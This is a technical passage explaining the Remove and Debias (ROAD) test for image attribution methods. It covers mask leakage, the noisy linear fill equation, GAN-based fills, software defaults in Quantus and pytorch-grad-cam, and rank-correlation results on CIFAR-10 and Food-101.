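Feature information is what the filled image adds about the class when the mask is already known. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is the class information in the mask that the filled image doesn't reveal. If the hole is hard to see, the mitigator is large and cancels much of the mask information. Leakage occurs when the mask information is larger than the mitigator.

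### An object on the left or the right

Rong and colleagues illustrate leakage with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right side of an image. Suppose that both classes are equally common and the background contains no clue. A good attribution map marks the object, which the test then removes.

With a fixed fill, the object leaves a visible hole. The mask alone determines the class, so the mask information is 1 bit. The filled image adds nothing more, so the feature information is 0. The mask is visible in the filled image, so the mitigator is also 0. The outcome is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit. The retrained classifier learns that a hole on the left means the object was on the left. It is always right, so a perfect map gets the worst possible score under MoRF.

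Now suppose the fill blends in so well that every filled image looks like empty background. The mask still determines the class, but we can no longer see the mask, so the mitigator rises to 1 bit and the outcome is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The retrained classifier can only guess, so the good map gets the best possible score.

Two bad attribution maps are useful for comparison. One marks random pixels, and removing them leaves enough of the object to recognise it, while the other marks the empty side of the image, so removing those pixels leaves the object untouched.

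| Map | Fill | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the object | visible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Marks the object | undetectable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Marks random pixels | either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Marks the empty side | either | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

With a visible fill, all three maps score 1 bit, so the test cannot distinguish a perfect map from a useless one. Only the perfect map reaches 0 when the fill is undetectable.

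Rong and colleagues say the test should estimate feature information, but in this example it is 0 for both the map that marks the object and the map that marks the empty side. The second map leaves the object visible, but the mask already reveals the class, so the pixels add no information. The total outcome under an undetectable fill does distinguish the two maps.

### Fills that reveal the mask and fills that hide it

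Rong and colleagues call a fill, or imputation, invertible if we can recover both the mask and the remaining original pixels from the filled image. A reserved colour that never occurs in the photographs would make this possible. No uncertainty about the mask then remains once we have seen the filled image, so the mitigator has to be zero:

$$0 \le I(C;M \mid x') \le H(M \mid x') = 0$$

If a fill is invertible, meaning the mask can be recovered from the modified image, all of the mask information counts towards the outcome. Whether a fixed fill is invertible also depends on the images. Black pixels stand out in a photograph of a beach, but many of them would be invisible in a scan with a black background.

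The opposite ideal is minimally revealing imputation, which has two conditions:

$$I(x';M \mid C) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(x';M) \approx 0$$

Under the first condition, the filled image contains no clue to the mask if we already know the class. Under the second, it contains hardly any clue to the mask at all. These conditions limit leakage because of another identity, which follows from the same argument about the order in which we receive information:

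$$I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x') = I(x';M) - I(x';M \mid C)$$

The left side, the mask information minus the mitigator, is the amount of leakage. Mutual information is never negative, so leakage cannot be larger than $I(x';M)$, the number of bits of information about the mask that the filled image contains. A fill that makes the mask hard to detect therefore limits leakage even if it does not meet the first condition.

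Ideally, $I(x';M)$ would be zero, but Rong and colleagues argue that this is impossible in general. If the image and the mask both contain information about the class, they also contain information about each other. For example, if there are two equally common classes, one guess might be based on the filled image and another on the mask. If each guess is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right in 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 4 percent, so they agree 68 percent of the time. Two unrelated guesses would agree 50 percent of the time. Knowing one guess therefore provides about 0.1 bits of information about the other.

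This argument is strict only for two classes and only if the first condition holds. With four equally common classes, the mask might separate classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4, while the filled image separates odd-numbered classes from even-numbered ones. Both would then carry information about the class but be independent of each other. Such an exact split is unlikely in real photographs.

### How much do real masks reveal?

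Rong and colleagues measured leakage on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They made masks with eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each used alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. They then trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from only the mask, a pattern of ones and zeros with no pixel values from the photograph.

This classifier reached almost 80 percent accuracy on the masks from SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients. A ResNet-18 given the full images reached about 85 percent, and guessing would give 10 percent. The masks therefore contained nearly as much usable information about the class as the full images.

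A second experiment tested whether the mask could be recovered from a filled image. With a fixed fill, marking every pixel of the fill colour as removed is nearly enough. As a stronger test, the researchers removed pixels at random and trained a small network of three convolutional layers to predict which pixels were original. It made almost no errors with a fixed fill. This means the fill was close to invertible and the mitigator close to zero, so almost all of the mask information could pass into the test outcome.

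The mask-only result is not enough to support Rong and colleagues' claim that the pixel values do not play an important role in the evaluation. The mask and the remaining pixels may contain the same information, and a classifier trained without the pixels can't show which of the two a retrained classifier would use.

A more direct check is to hide the mask while keeping the same original pixels. The researchers removed the top half of the pixels ranked by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, then retrained classifiers on the resulting images. Accuracy was 74.95 percent with a fixed fill and 67.52 percent with ROAD's interpolated fill. About 7 points seem to depend on how visible the mask is. The remaining 67 points could come from the pixel values or from traces of the mask that interpolation does not hide.

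Masks may reveal so much partly because most attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, explain the score of one chosen class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) showed that this choice can leak the label. If a researcher supplies the true label, the method can give low scores to evidence against it, and the top-ranked features may then predict the label better than the complete input does. In one example, a patient's hospital notes imply a 55 percent chance of readmission. The notes include the phrase "denies chest pain", and if an explanation leaves out the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80 percent.

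Computing the attribution map for the predicted class instead of the true label avoids part of this problem. The map then depends only on the image and the classifier, so on average it cannot add information about the true label that the image lacks. But it can still reveal the classifier's prediction. A network trained on the masks may only have to decode the prediction that the original classifier made from the full photograph, which would explain an accuracy just below the original's.

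### Classifiers that never learned to read masks

The derivation applies to classifiers trained on filled images. The upper bound on accuracy holds for every classifier, but the lower bound holds only for the best possible one, and retraining brings a classifier close to it. The original classifier was trained on intact photographs, so it could not learn that a grey hole on the left means an object on the left. In the left-or-right example with a fixed fill, it might do no better than guessing, even though the filled image contains the full 1 bit of class information.

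Rong and colleagues found that the two classifiers can differ widely in accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy after pixels ranked by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients are removed in MoRF order and replaced with a fixed fill.

| Pixels removed | Retrained classifier | Original classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 74.94 | 44.06 |
| 50 percent | 74.95 | 14.67 |
| 90 percent | 65.18 | 10.90 |

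The same attribution map looks poor with retraining and excellent without it. The retrained classifier can infer the class from the shape of the mask, while much of the original classifier's drop in accuracy may come from the unfamiliar grey pixels.

The shape of a hole can affect the original classifier's answer if it happens to resemble something in the training photographs. For example, the classifier may label an oval region "balloon", and a grey bird-shaped patch might look enough like a bird to preserve the right label. These resemblances are accidental, but retraining teaches a classifier to use any regular link between masks and classes.

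Rong and colleagues list the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues among the evaluations that leakage fundamentally influences. Their derivation does not support this, because the deletion test uses the original classifier without retraining it. ROAD does the same, so its fill has to keep the altered image close enough to an ordinary photograph for that classifier to handle. Hiding the mask is not the fill's main benefit in practice, because a classifier that isn't retrained can't learn to use the mask.

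## How does Remove and Debias fill the gaps and compute a score?

Remove and Debias (ROAD) is a removal test that leaves the original classifier unchanged and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. Rong and colleagues call this fill Noisy Linear Imputation. They wanted it to approximate minimally revealing imputation, which hides the mask, and to run quickly, because the test fills every image in a dataset many times. They also wanted as few adjustable settings as possible, since each one can change the result.

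### The algorithm

The test starts with a trained classifier $f$, an attribution method and $N$ labelled test images.

1. Compute an attribution map for every test image and rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
2. Choose a percentage $k$ and a removal order, and mark the top $k$ percent of the ranking for MoRF or the bottom $k$ percent for LeRF.
3. Compute a value for every marked pixel from its neighbours, using the fill equation below.
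4. Add a small random number to each computed value.
5. Run $f$ on the filled image and check whether it predicts the true label.
6. Record the share of the $N$ images that $f$ classifies correctly.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other percentages and the other order.

The result for each order is a curve of accuracy against percentage removed:

$$A(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i\big]$$

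Here $x_i^{(k)}$ is the $i$-th image after filling, $y_i$ is its true label, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.

This procedure requires no training, and only the test images need attribution maps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Rong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5 percent of the intact test images correctly. Because the noise is random, the curves vary slightly between runs, so they averaged five runs. The standard deviation across runs was at most 0.13 percentage points for the two attribution methods whose accuracies they list in full.

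### The fill equation

Let $x_{i,j}$ be the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, in one colour channel. Before noise, the fill sets each removed pixel to

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{p \in D} x_p + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in E} x_q$$

Here $D$ is the set of the four direct neighbours, which share a side with the pixel, and $E$ is the set of the four diagonal neighbours, which touch it only at a corner. A direct neighbour is one horizontal or vertical step away and a diagonal neighbour is two, so Rong and colleagues gave direct neighbours twice the weight. The eight weights must add up to 1 so that a pixel removed from a patch of uniform colour gets the same colour back. If $w$ is the diagonal weight, then $4 \times 2w + 4w = 12w = 1$, which gives 1/12 for diagonal neighbours and 1/6 for direct ones.

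The approach relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. On CIFAR-10, a pixel has a correlation of 0.89 with a direct neighbour and 0.82 with a diagonal one. This justifies estimating a pixel from its neighbours, but the neighbours' weights come from their distances on the grid, not from a fit to the data.

For the same reason, the fill does not work for most other kinds of data. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that it depends so heavily on the properties of images that ROAD applies only to vision. In a table of patient records, for example, the column next to "age" might be "blood pressure", and averaging the columns on either side of a missing entry would produce a meaningless number.

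### When removed pixels touch

If all eight neighbours of a removed pixel are intact, we can compute its value directly. If some of them are also missing, their values are unknown too, and the equations depend on each other. We then have one equation for every removed pixel and solve them all together. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the list of unknown values, $W$ for the matrix of weights between removed pixels, and $\mathbf{c}$ for the contributions of the intact neighbours. The equations become

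$$\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{c}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad (I - W)\,\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{c}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels with half of them removed, there are 25,088 unknowns in each colour channel, and the matrix has about 629 million entries. But each equation involves only one pixel and its eight neighbours, so at most nine entries in a row differ from zero, or about 226,000 in total. Standard software solves such sparse systems efficiently. The three colour channels have the same mask and therefore the same matrix, and only $\mathbf{c}$ differs between them.

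Before ROAD adds noise, every filled value is an average of intact values, either directly or through other filled pixels, so it cannot be brighter than the brightest intact pixel or darker than the darkest. An isolated missing pixel in a smooth region gets almost its original value back. Inside a large hole, the fill changes gradually from one edge to the other and contains none of the original texture.

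If only one pixel remains, the whole image takes on its colour. If none remains, every uniform image satisfies the equations, so they no longer determine a fill. A ROAD curve therefore has to stop before 100 percent of the pixels are removed, and Rong and colleagues stop at 90 percent. ROAD's MoRF and LeRF curves have no shared end point, unlike the curves for a fixed fill.

Pixels at the border of the image have fewer than eight neighbours. The code by Leemann (2022), one of ROAD's two lead authors, drops the missing neighbours and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 again. A corner pixel has two direct neighbours and one diagonal neighbour, whose weights sum to 5/12, so rescaling gives each direct neighbour 2/5 and the diagonal one 1/5. Any other border pixel has three direct neighbours, which get 1/4 each, and two diagonal ones, which get 1/8 each.

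### A worked example

Take a patch of three rows and four columns that contains a vertical edge. The two left columns have the value 0.2 and the two right columns 0.8:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & a & b & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mask removes the two central pixels of the middle row, $a$ and $b$, whose original values were 0.2 and 0.8. Three of the direct neighbours of $a$ have the value 0.2, and the fourth is $b$. Two of its diagonal neighbours are 0.2 and two are 0.8. The fill equation gives

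$$a = \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + b}{6} + \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8}{12} = 0.2667 + \frac{b}{6}$$

and in the same way

$$b = \frac{0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + a}{6} + \frac{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8}{12} = 0.5667 + \frac{a}{6}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $a \approx 0.371$ and $b \approx 0.629$. A fixed fill with the patch mean would set both pixels to 0.5.

| Middle row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
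|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fixed fill | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear fill, before noise | 0.2 | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.8 |

The fixed fill leaves a flat grey block with a jump of 0.3 on either side. The linear fill leaves a ramp whose outer steps are about 0.17, so the hole is harder to spot. But the ramp still shows the edge faintly, because the contrast between the two central pixels falls from 0.6 to 0.257, about 43 percent of the original.

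This trace comes from the ten intact pixels, which still show an edge above and below the gap. The removed values are not in the equations. A person looking at the patch would also guess that the edge continues, but the fill draws the continued edge into the image, where the classifier can use it. If the edge was the evidence for the class, removing these two pixels has less effect than the attribution map suggests.

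### Why add noise?

Without noise, each filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted mean of its neighbours, so a single 3 by 3 convolutional filter could detect it. In the example, the original value of $a$ was 0.2 and the weighted mean of its original neighbours was 0.4, a mismatch of 0.2, while the filled value has no mismatch. A network retrained on filled images could learn this linear rule and recover the mask, so Rong and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mismatch at $a$ now varies with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a mismatch of 0.2 could belong to either an original or a filled pixel.

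The noise may have another benefit, because it restores some variation to the filled pixels. Averages vary less than the data they come from, and van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, traces several biases in statistical work with filled-in data to this loss of variability. The noise does not restore texture, because the code draws it independently for every pixel and colour channel.

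The best amount of noise probably varies across an image. A little noise makes filled pixels resemble their surroundings in grass or fur, but the same noise could make them detectable in a clear sky, where real pixels match their neighbours almost perfectly.

Noise also barely hides the trace of the edge. The difference between $a$ and $b$ is 0.257 before noise, and noise of 0.1 on each pixel gives that difference a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the left pixel would come out brighter than the right one in only about 3 percent of draws.

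### How hard are the filled pixels to detect?

Rong and colleagues repeated their detection test with the new fill. In this test, a small network predicts which pixels are original. If a fill were perfect, the network could do no better than always guess the more common kind of pixel, so its error rate would be 10 percent with a tenth of the pixels filled and 50 percent with half filled.

The error rate with the noisy linear fill was much higher than the near-zero rate with a fixed fill, and significantly closer to the rate with a perfect fill. Rong and colleagues plot the error rates for different shares of removed pixels but do not give the numbers, so the plots show that the noisy linear fill is better but not exactly by how much.

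The test covers only masks of randomly scattered pixels. An attribution method such as Grad-CAM produces solid blobs, and the fill inside a large blob is a smooth ramp with fine noise on top. Few photographs contain that pattern, so those filled pixels may be easier to detect. A larger network might also detect filled pixels that this small one misses.

### The GAN fill

Rong and colleagues also tried a more elaborate fill, Generative Adversarial Imputation Nets (GAIN), which adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN) to missing data. In a GAN, two networks compete during training. The generator produces artificial images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIN, the generator fills in the missing pixels, and the discriminator predicts whether each pixel is original. The discriminator has the same task as the network in the detection test, and the generator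 learns to make that task difficult.

GAIN has two settings to tune. One determines how strongly training penalises the generator for changing pixels that were not missing. The other, the hint rate, controls how much help the discriminator gets, to keep it and the generator evenly matched. The researchers tried four values of each, trained GAIN with all 16 combinations for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), and compared the filled images with the originals. The mean squared error ranged from 0.0085 to 0.0484. The best combination used the largest penalty they tried, so an even larger one might have done better.

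For a removal test, it is questionable to choose the model that best reproduces the original pixels. A fill that restored every pixel would hide the mask and keep the image ordinary, but it would also restore the evidence the test is meant to remove, so accuracy would stay the same however many pixels were replaced, whether the attribution map was good or bad.

When Rong and colleagues removed the top half of the pixels ranked by SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the original classifier was right 66.55 percent of the time with the GAN fill and 45.63 percent with the noisy linear fill. Accuracy may be higher with the GAN partly because it restores some of the removed evidence and partly because its images resemble natural images more closely.

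Rong and colleagues rejected the GAN fill for several reasons, although it produced the most natural images and came closest to a perfect fill in the detection test.

- It can invent features. In a filled photograph of a dog, the animal's body had a different colour and new patterns that were absent from the original. The classifier may respond to such features, which have nothing to do with the attribution map.
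- It produces artefacts when few pixels remain. With 90 percent removed, these could distort the results again.
- It needs tuning, and its settings are further ways to influence the outcome. For Food-101, the researchers used a different hint rate.
- It needs its own training for each dataset, which takes a lot of computation.

Once the GAN is trained, using it takes only slightly longer than the noisy linear fill. Testing one attribution method on CIFAR-10 without retraining the classifier took 35.0 seconds with the GAN fill, 33.3 seconds with the noisy linear fill and 18.0 seconds with a fixed fill. Solving the equations for the linear fill therefore nearly doubles the time the test takes with a fixed fill.

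### Reading the two curves

Lower accuracy is better on a MoRF curve, and higher accuracy is better on a LeRF curve. The table shows a clear difference between two methods that Rong and colleagues tested. Both use SmoothGrad, but one applies it to Integrated Gradients and the other to Guided Backprop. The accuracies are for the original classifier on CIFAR-10 with the noisy linear fill.

| Pixels removed | Integrated Gradients, MoRF | Integrated Gradients, LeRF | Guided Backprop, MoRF | Guided Backprop, LeRF |
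|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 67.66 | 82.20 | 74.57 | 71.84 |
| 30 percent | 54.05 | 81.76 | 68.70 | 63.79 |
| 50 percent | 45.63 | 80.97 | 64.82 | 59.69 |
| 70 percent | 36.87 | 77.89 | 57.68 | 55.09 |
| 90 percent | 24.55 | 56.74 | 32.59 | 35.72 |

With SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, removing the top-ranked half of the pixels cuts accuracy from 84.5 to 45.63 percent, while removing the bottom-ranked half lowers it by less than 4 points. The ranking clearly separates the pixels that matter most for accuracy from the rest.

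With SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop, accuracy falls in both orders, and up to 70 percent removal it falls further when the pixels ranked least relevant are removed first. Removing the half ranked most relevant (MoRF) lowers accuracy by about 20 points, and removing the other half (LeRF) lowers it even more, so the MoRF curve alone could make the method look moderately good. For a random ranking, the two curves would coincide on average, so the gap between them helps us check whether a ranking contains any information.

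### From curves to one number

Researchers who compare many methods and classifiers often want a single score instead of two curves. One option is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which earlier removal tests also used. It is the average drop in the classifier's output over all removal steps, counting the intact image as a step with no drop. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) applied AOPC to ROAD in *H-Sets* to evaluate a new attribution method that looks for groups of interacting pixels. They chose ROAD because insertion and deletion introduce artefacts and Remove and Retrain (ROAR) needs retraining, which takes a lot of computation. They remove pixels in MoRF order, so a higher score is better.

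For the accuracies above, at all seven percentages that Rong and colleagues used, the formula gives 0.317 for SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients and 0.193 for SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop. The second score looks acceptable because the formula leaves out the LeRF curve. The scores also depend on the choice of percentages. Five of the seven are at or below 50, so early drops in accuracy count for more than they would with evenly spaced percentages.

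Mehrotra and colleagues say the test measures accuracy, but their formula uses the classifier's output for the class it originally predicted, which can fall without any change in accuracy. They also say they remove the five most important features at each step, but they probably mean 5 percent, because removing five pixels at a time from a 224 by 224 image would take about 10,000 steps.

Their scores are averages over 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, with five runs. For the network VGG16 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 0.13 and H-Sets 0.34. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, they scored 0.61 and 0.65 for the same network. The almost fivefold difference between the Integrated Gradients scores doesn't mean the method is that much more faithful on CUB. As with deletion scores, comparisons are safest between methods tested on the same images and the same classifier.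 Even then, a ranking depends on which methods are included. In an additional experiment, the older method DeepLIFT scored 0.43 for VGG16 on ImageNet, above H-Sets.

Rong and colleagues found that their fill made the two orders agree much more often, but some inconsistencies remained. Mehrotra and colleagues overstate this finding when they justify using only MoRF by saying the original paper found that both orders give the same results.

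A score that combines both orders avoids relying on one of them. Averaging each curve over its percentages and taking half the difference gives

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{LeRF}} - \overline{\mathrm{MoRF}}}{2}$$

A higher score is better, and a random ranking should score about zero. For SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, the averages over the seven percentages are 77.6 for LeRF and 48.3 for MoRF, which gives 14.6 points. For SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop, they are 59.2 and 62.4, which gives -1.6. A problem is visible in this negative score that was not visible in the MoRF score alone. However, a method with one excellent curve and one poor curve can get the same combined score as a method that is mediocre in both orders.

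### What the software does by default

Many researchers run ROAD through existing packages, whose defaults differ from the settings in the paper. Mehrotra and colleagues used Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, which measures accuracy as the paper does. By default it returns a list of values rather than a single aggregate, and users can supply their own percentages. It takes absolute values of the attributions only if the user asks, so by default pixels with strongly negative attributions count as the least relevant.

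The Python package pytorch-grad-cam, which provides attribution methods for computer vision and is documented in its *Introduction*, can compute the combined score directly. Its version of ROAD measures the classifier's confidence in a chosen class for each image, so it scores individual explanations rather than measuring accuracy over a dataset. Users can measure confidence by the class's raw score or its probability, but combined scores from the two are not comparable.

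pytorch-grad-cam averages over the 10th to 90th percentiles in steps of 10, whereas most of the paper's percentages are in the lower half of the range. For a single measurement, the default percentile is 80 for MoRF and 20 for LeRF. The percentile is a cut-off in the pixel ranking, so the MoRF default removes the top 20 percent of pixels, not 80 percent.

The most important difference is the noise. Both packages use a default of 0.01, a tenth of the value in the paper. In the worked example, this would leave the trace of the edge practically untouched. It would also make filled pixels easier to detect in textured regions, because they would differ little from the weighted mean. This is a drawback if a classifier is retrained on the filled images, because it could learn to recognise those pixels. ROAD uses the original classifier, for which less noise might even help, since it disturbs the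 image less.

The effect of a noise setting also depends on how the user has scaled the images, because the code adds noise of the same size whatever the scale. Many classifiers take pixel values divided by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.1 after the division corresponds to only 0.025 before it. The code also does not clip the results, so on unscaled images, noise of 0.1 can give dark pixels negative values, which no original pixel has.

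The fill function in pytorch-grad-cam, a copy of Leemann's code, accepts a list of neighbour weights but ignores it and uses 1/6 and 1/12, so changing the weights requires editing the code. Its masks use 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to remove, the opposite of the paper's convention, so passing it a mask in the paper's format would replace the pixels that were supposed to stay. A published ROAD score is hard to reproduce without knowing the noise level, the scaling of the images, the percentages of pixels removed, the removal order and whether the score measures accuracy or confidence.

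## What did the first experiments with Remove and Debias find?

Nobody knows the correct ranking of attribution methods, so Rong and colleagues tested whether ROAD's rankings were consistent. If MoRF and LeRF both measure faithfulness, they should rank the methods in roughly the same order. If retraining only adapts the classifier to altered images, a fill that keeps the images ordinary should produce the same ranking without retraining. ROAD did well on both tests with small images. On larger photographs, skipping retraining still made little difference to the ranking, but the MoRF and LeRF rankings no longer agreed.

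### The design

The researchers tested the eight attribution methods from their leakage experiments, four based on Integrated Gradients and four on Guided Backprop. For the main experiments, they used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiments on Food-101, which has much larger photographs, using a ResNet-50 that classified 81.67 percent of the intact test images correctly.

The researchers varied the removal order (MoRF or LeRF), the fill (fixed, noisy linear or GAN) and whether they retrained the classifier, giving twelve versions of the test. ROAR uses MoRF, the fixed fill and retraining. ROAD uses the noisy linear fill without retraining, in either order. They ran every version with seven percentages of pixels removed, between 10% and 90%, and averaged the results of five runs. The versions with retraining need 336 new classifiers for a single run (eight attribution methods,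 seven percentages, two orders and three fills). On Food-101, the researchers trained more than 1,000 classifiers.

At each percentage, they ranked the eight methods from best to worst and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the rankings from two versions of the test. For eight methods, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{8\,(8^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{84}$$

where $d$ is the number of places by which a method's rank differs. If two neighbours swap places and the rest stay put, the correlation is 0.98. If every method moves by two places, it is 0.62.

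With only eight methods, a correlation of 0.3 or -0.3 could easily be chance, because the correlation between two random rankings of eight has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38. Averaging over seven percentages helps only a little if the ranking hardly changes from one percentage to the next. The spread that Rong and colleagues report, at most 0.05, covers only differences between runs with the same eight methods.

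### Agreement on CIFAR-10

The clearest example involves the four methods based on Integrated Gradients. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two removal orders ranked them as follows, from best to worst:

- MoRF: plain Integrated Gradients, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, SmoothGrad
- LeRF: SmoothGrad, plain Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad.

SmoothGrad ranked last in MoRF and first in LeRF, and the rank correlation between the two lists was -0.4. With the noisy linear fill and retraining, both orders gave the earlier LeRF ranking, so SmoothGrad moved from worst to best in MoRF.

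For all eight methods, the rank correlations on CIFAR-10 were:

| Comparison | Fixed fill | Noisy linear fill | GAN fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained classifier | -0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original classifier | 0.01 | 0.58 | -0.07 |
| Retrained and original classifier, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original classifier, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With the fixed fill, the methods' ranking in one removal order does not predict their ranking in the other. The noisy linear fill raised the agreement between the two orders to about 0.6. This is a large improvement, but a typical method can still move by two places out of eight. The rankings from the retrained and the original classifier agree much more closely. On this basis, Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining is no longer justified.

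That comparison used the same noisy linear fill for both classifiers. ROAR uses a fixed fill, and its rank correlation with ROAD in MoRF order was only 0.66. Some disagreement is desirable if class information leaking through the mask distorts ROAR's ranking, but it means that ROAD can't be used to reproduce ROAR's results with less computation.

Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain a large part of the inconsistency between MoRF and LeRF. This fits the results with retraining, where switching from the fixed to the noisy linear fill changed the MoRF ranking (the correlation between old and new was 0.68) more than the LeRF ranking (0.87). We would expect the MoRF ranking to change because leakage makes good maps look bad in MoRF.

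The improvement was equally large without retraining. The LeRF ranking changed almost completely (0.10), and the MoRF ranking changed a good deal (0.43). This was probably because the fixed fill made the images unfamiliar, rather than because of leakage, since the original classifier never learned to read masks. When the researchers removed the half of the pixels that SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients ranked lowest, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 84.5 to 57.59 percent with the fixed fill, but only to 80.97 percent with the noisy linear fill. Both fills replaced the same pixels, so most of the drop with the fixed fill came from the fill itself.

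In the final ROAD results, the best methods in MoRF order were SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on Guided Backprop, and plain Integrated Gradients. These four also kept accuracy higher in LeRF order. Rong and colleagues then contradict their own list by naming Guided Backprop and its VarGrad version as bad in both orders. They probably meant the SmoothGrad version of Guided Backprop, which did perform poorly in both.

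Hooker and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than plain Integrated Gradients on larger photographs. In these experiments on CIFAR-10, however, plain Integrated Gradients did better than both, with both ROAD and ROAR. ROAD alone therefore can't explain the difference, and the dataset, image size or network must also matter.

### Running time

Evaluating Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 took 3,903 seconds (about 65 minutes) with ROAR and 33.3 seconds with ROAD, using one consumer graphics card and eight processor cores. Retraining with the noisy linear fill took 4,686 seconds, and retraining with the GAN fill took 6,421 seconds.

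Rong and colleagues report that ROAD takes 0.9 percent of ROAR's running time in a table, but 0.7 percent in the text. Dividing ROAD's time (33.3) by ROAR's (3,903) gives 0.9 percent, so the table is correct. The 0.7 percent matches 33.3 divided by 4,686, the time for retraining with the noisy linear fill. Either way, ROAD saves about 99 percent of the time.

All of this saving comes from skipping the retraining. Researchers had already spent years using a test that runs the original classifier with a fixed fill, which takes even less time than ROAD. The new fill has to provide a more trustworthy ranking, so the case for ROAD depends more on the rank correlations than on the running times.

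### Food-101

Rong and colleagues write in the main text that the Food-101 results support the findings from CIFAR-10, but the rank correlations in their appendix support only some of those findings.

| Comparison | Fixed fill | Noisy linear fill | GAN fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained classifier | -0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original classifier | 0.32 | -0.03 | -0.44 |
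| Retrained and original classifier, MoRF | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Retrained and original classifier, LeRF | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The agreement between the retrained and the original classifier is strong, at 0.81 in both orders. This is the better supported of ROAD's two claims, because the agreement holds for two datasets and two networks and is unlikely to be this strong by chance.

The MoRF and LeRF rankings agreed poorly with the noisy linear fill. With retraining, this fill improved their agreement, but only to 0.26. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, agreement fell from 0.32 with the fixed fill to -0.03 with the noisy linear fill. ROAD's MoRF ranking agreed much more with the fixed fill's LeRF ranking (0.85) than with ROAD's own LeRF ranking.

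Rong and colleagues acknowledge the decrease, which they call slight, and offer two replies. One is that the accuracy curves often lie very close together on Food-101, particularly without retraining, so small differences can change the ranking. This is plausible, but random noise in the fill can't explain the correlation of -0.03, which barely varied over the five runs. A different set of test photographs or another trained classifier might have produced a different ranking. If so, ROAD can't reliably rank these methods on Food-101, whichever removal order a researcher chooses.

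Their other reply is that perfect agreement between the two orders may not be desirable. That explains a correlation below 1, but not why the agreement disappeared on one dataset when it reached 0.58 on the other. The reply also weakens the CIFAR-10 result, because if the two orders should measure different things, closer agreement is not clearly an improvement.

Mehrotra and colleagues treated the two orders as equivalent and used only MoRF, which even the correlation of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 doesn't justify. Their experiments used large photographs and deep networks, so Food-101 with ResNet-50 is the closer comparison, and there the two rankings were unrelated.

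### The GAN fill as a test of the theory

Without retraining, the GAN fill had the lowest correlation between MoRF and LeRF of the three fills, at -0.07 on CIFAR-10 and -0.44 on Food-101. If a visible mask and unnatural images cause the inconsistency, it should have given the most consistent rankings, because it avoids both best. With retraining, its correlation was 0.32 on both datasets, about half the value for the noisy linear fill on CIFAR-10 and slightly above it on Food-101.

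One possible reason is that the GAN restores some of the evidence that the test is meant to remove. The attribution methods then differ less, and small effects can decide their ranking. With half the pixels removed in MoRF order, SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on Guided Backprop were 19 points apart with the noisy linear fill but only 3 points apart with the GAN fill. At 90 percent removal, the GAN fill reversed their ranking. The GAN fill made the images look natural and hid the mask well, but the two removal orders still disagreed.

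### Similar rankings from very different accuracies

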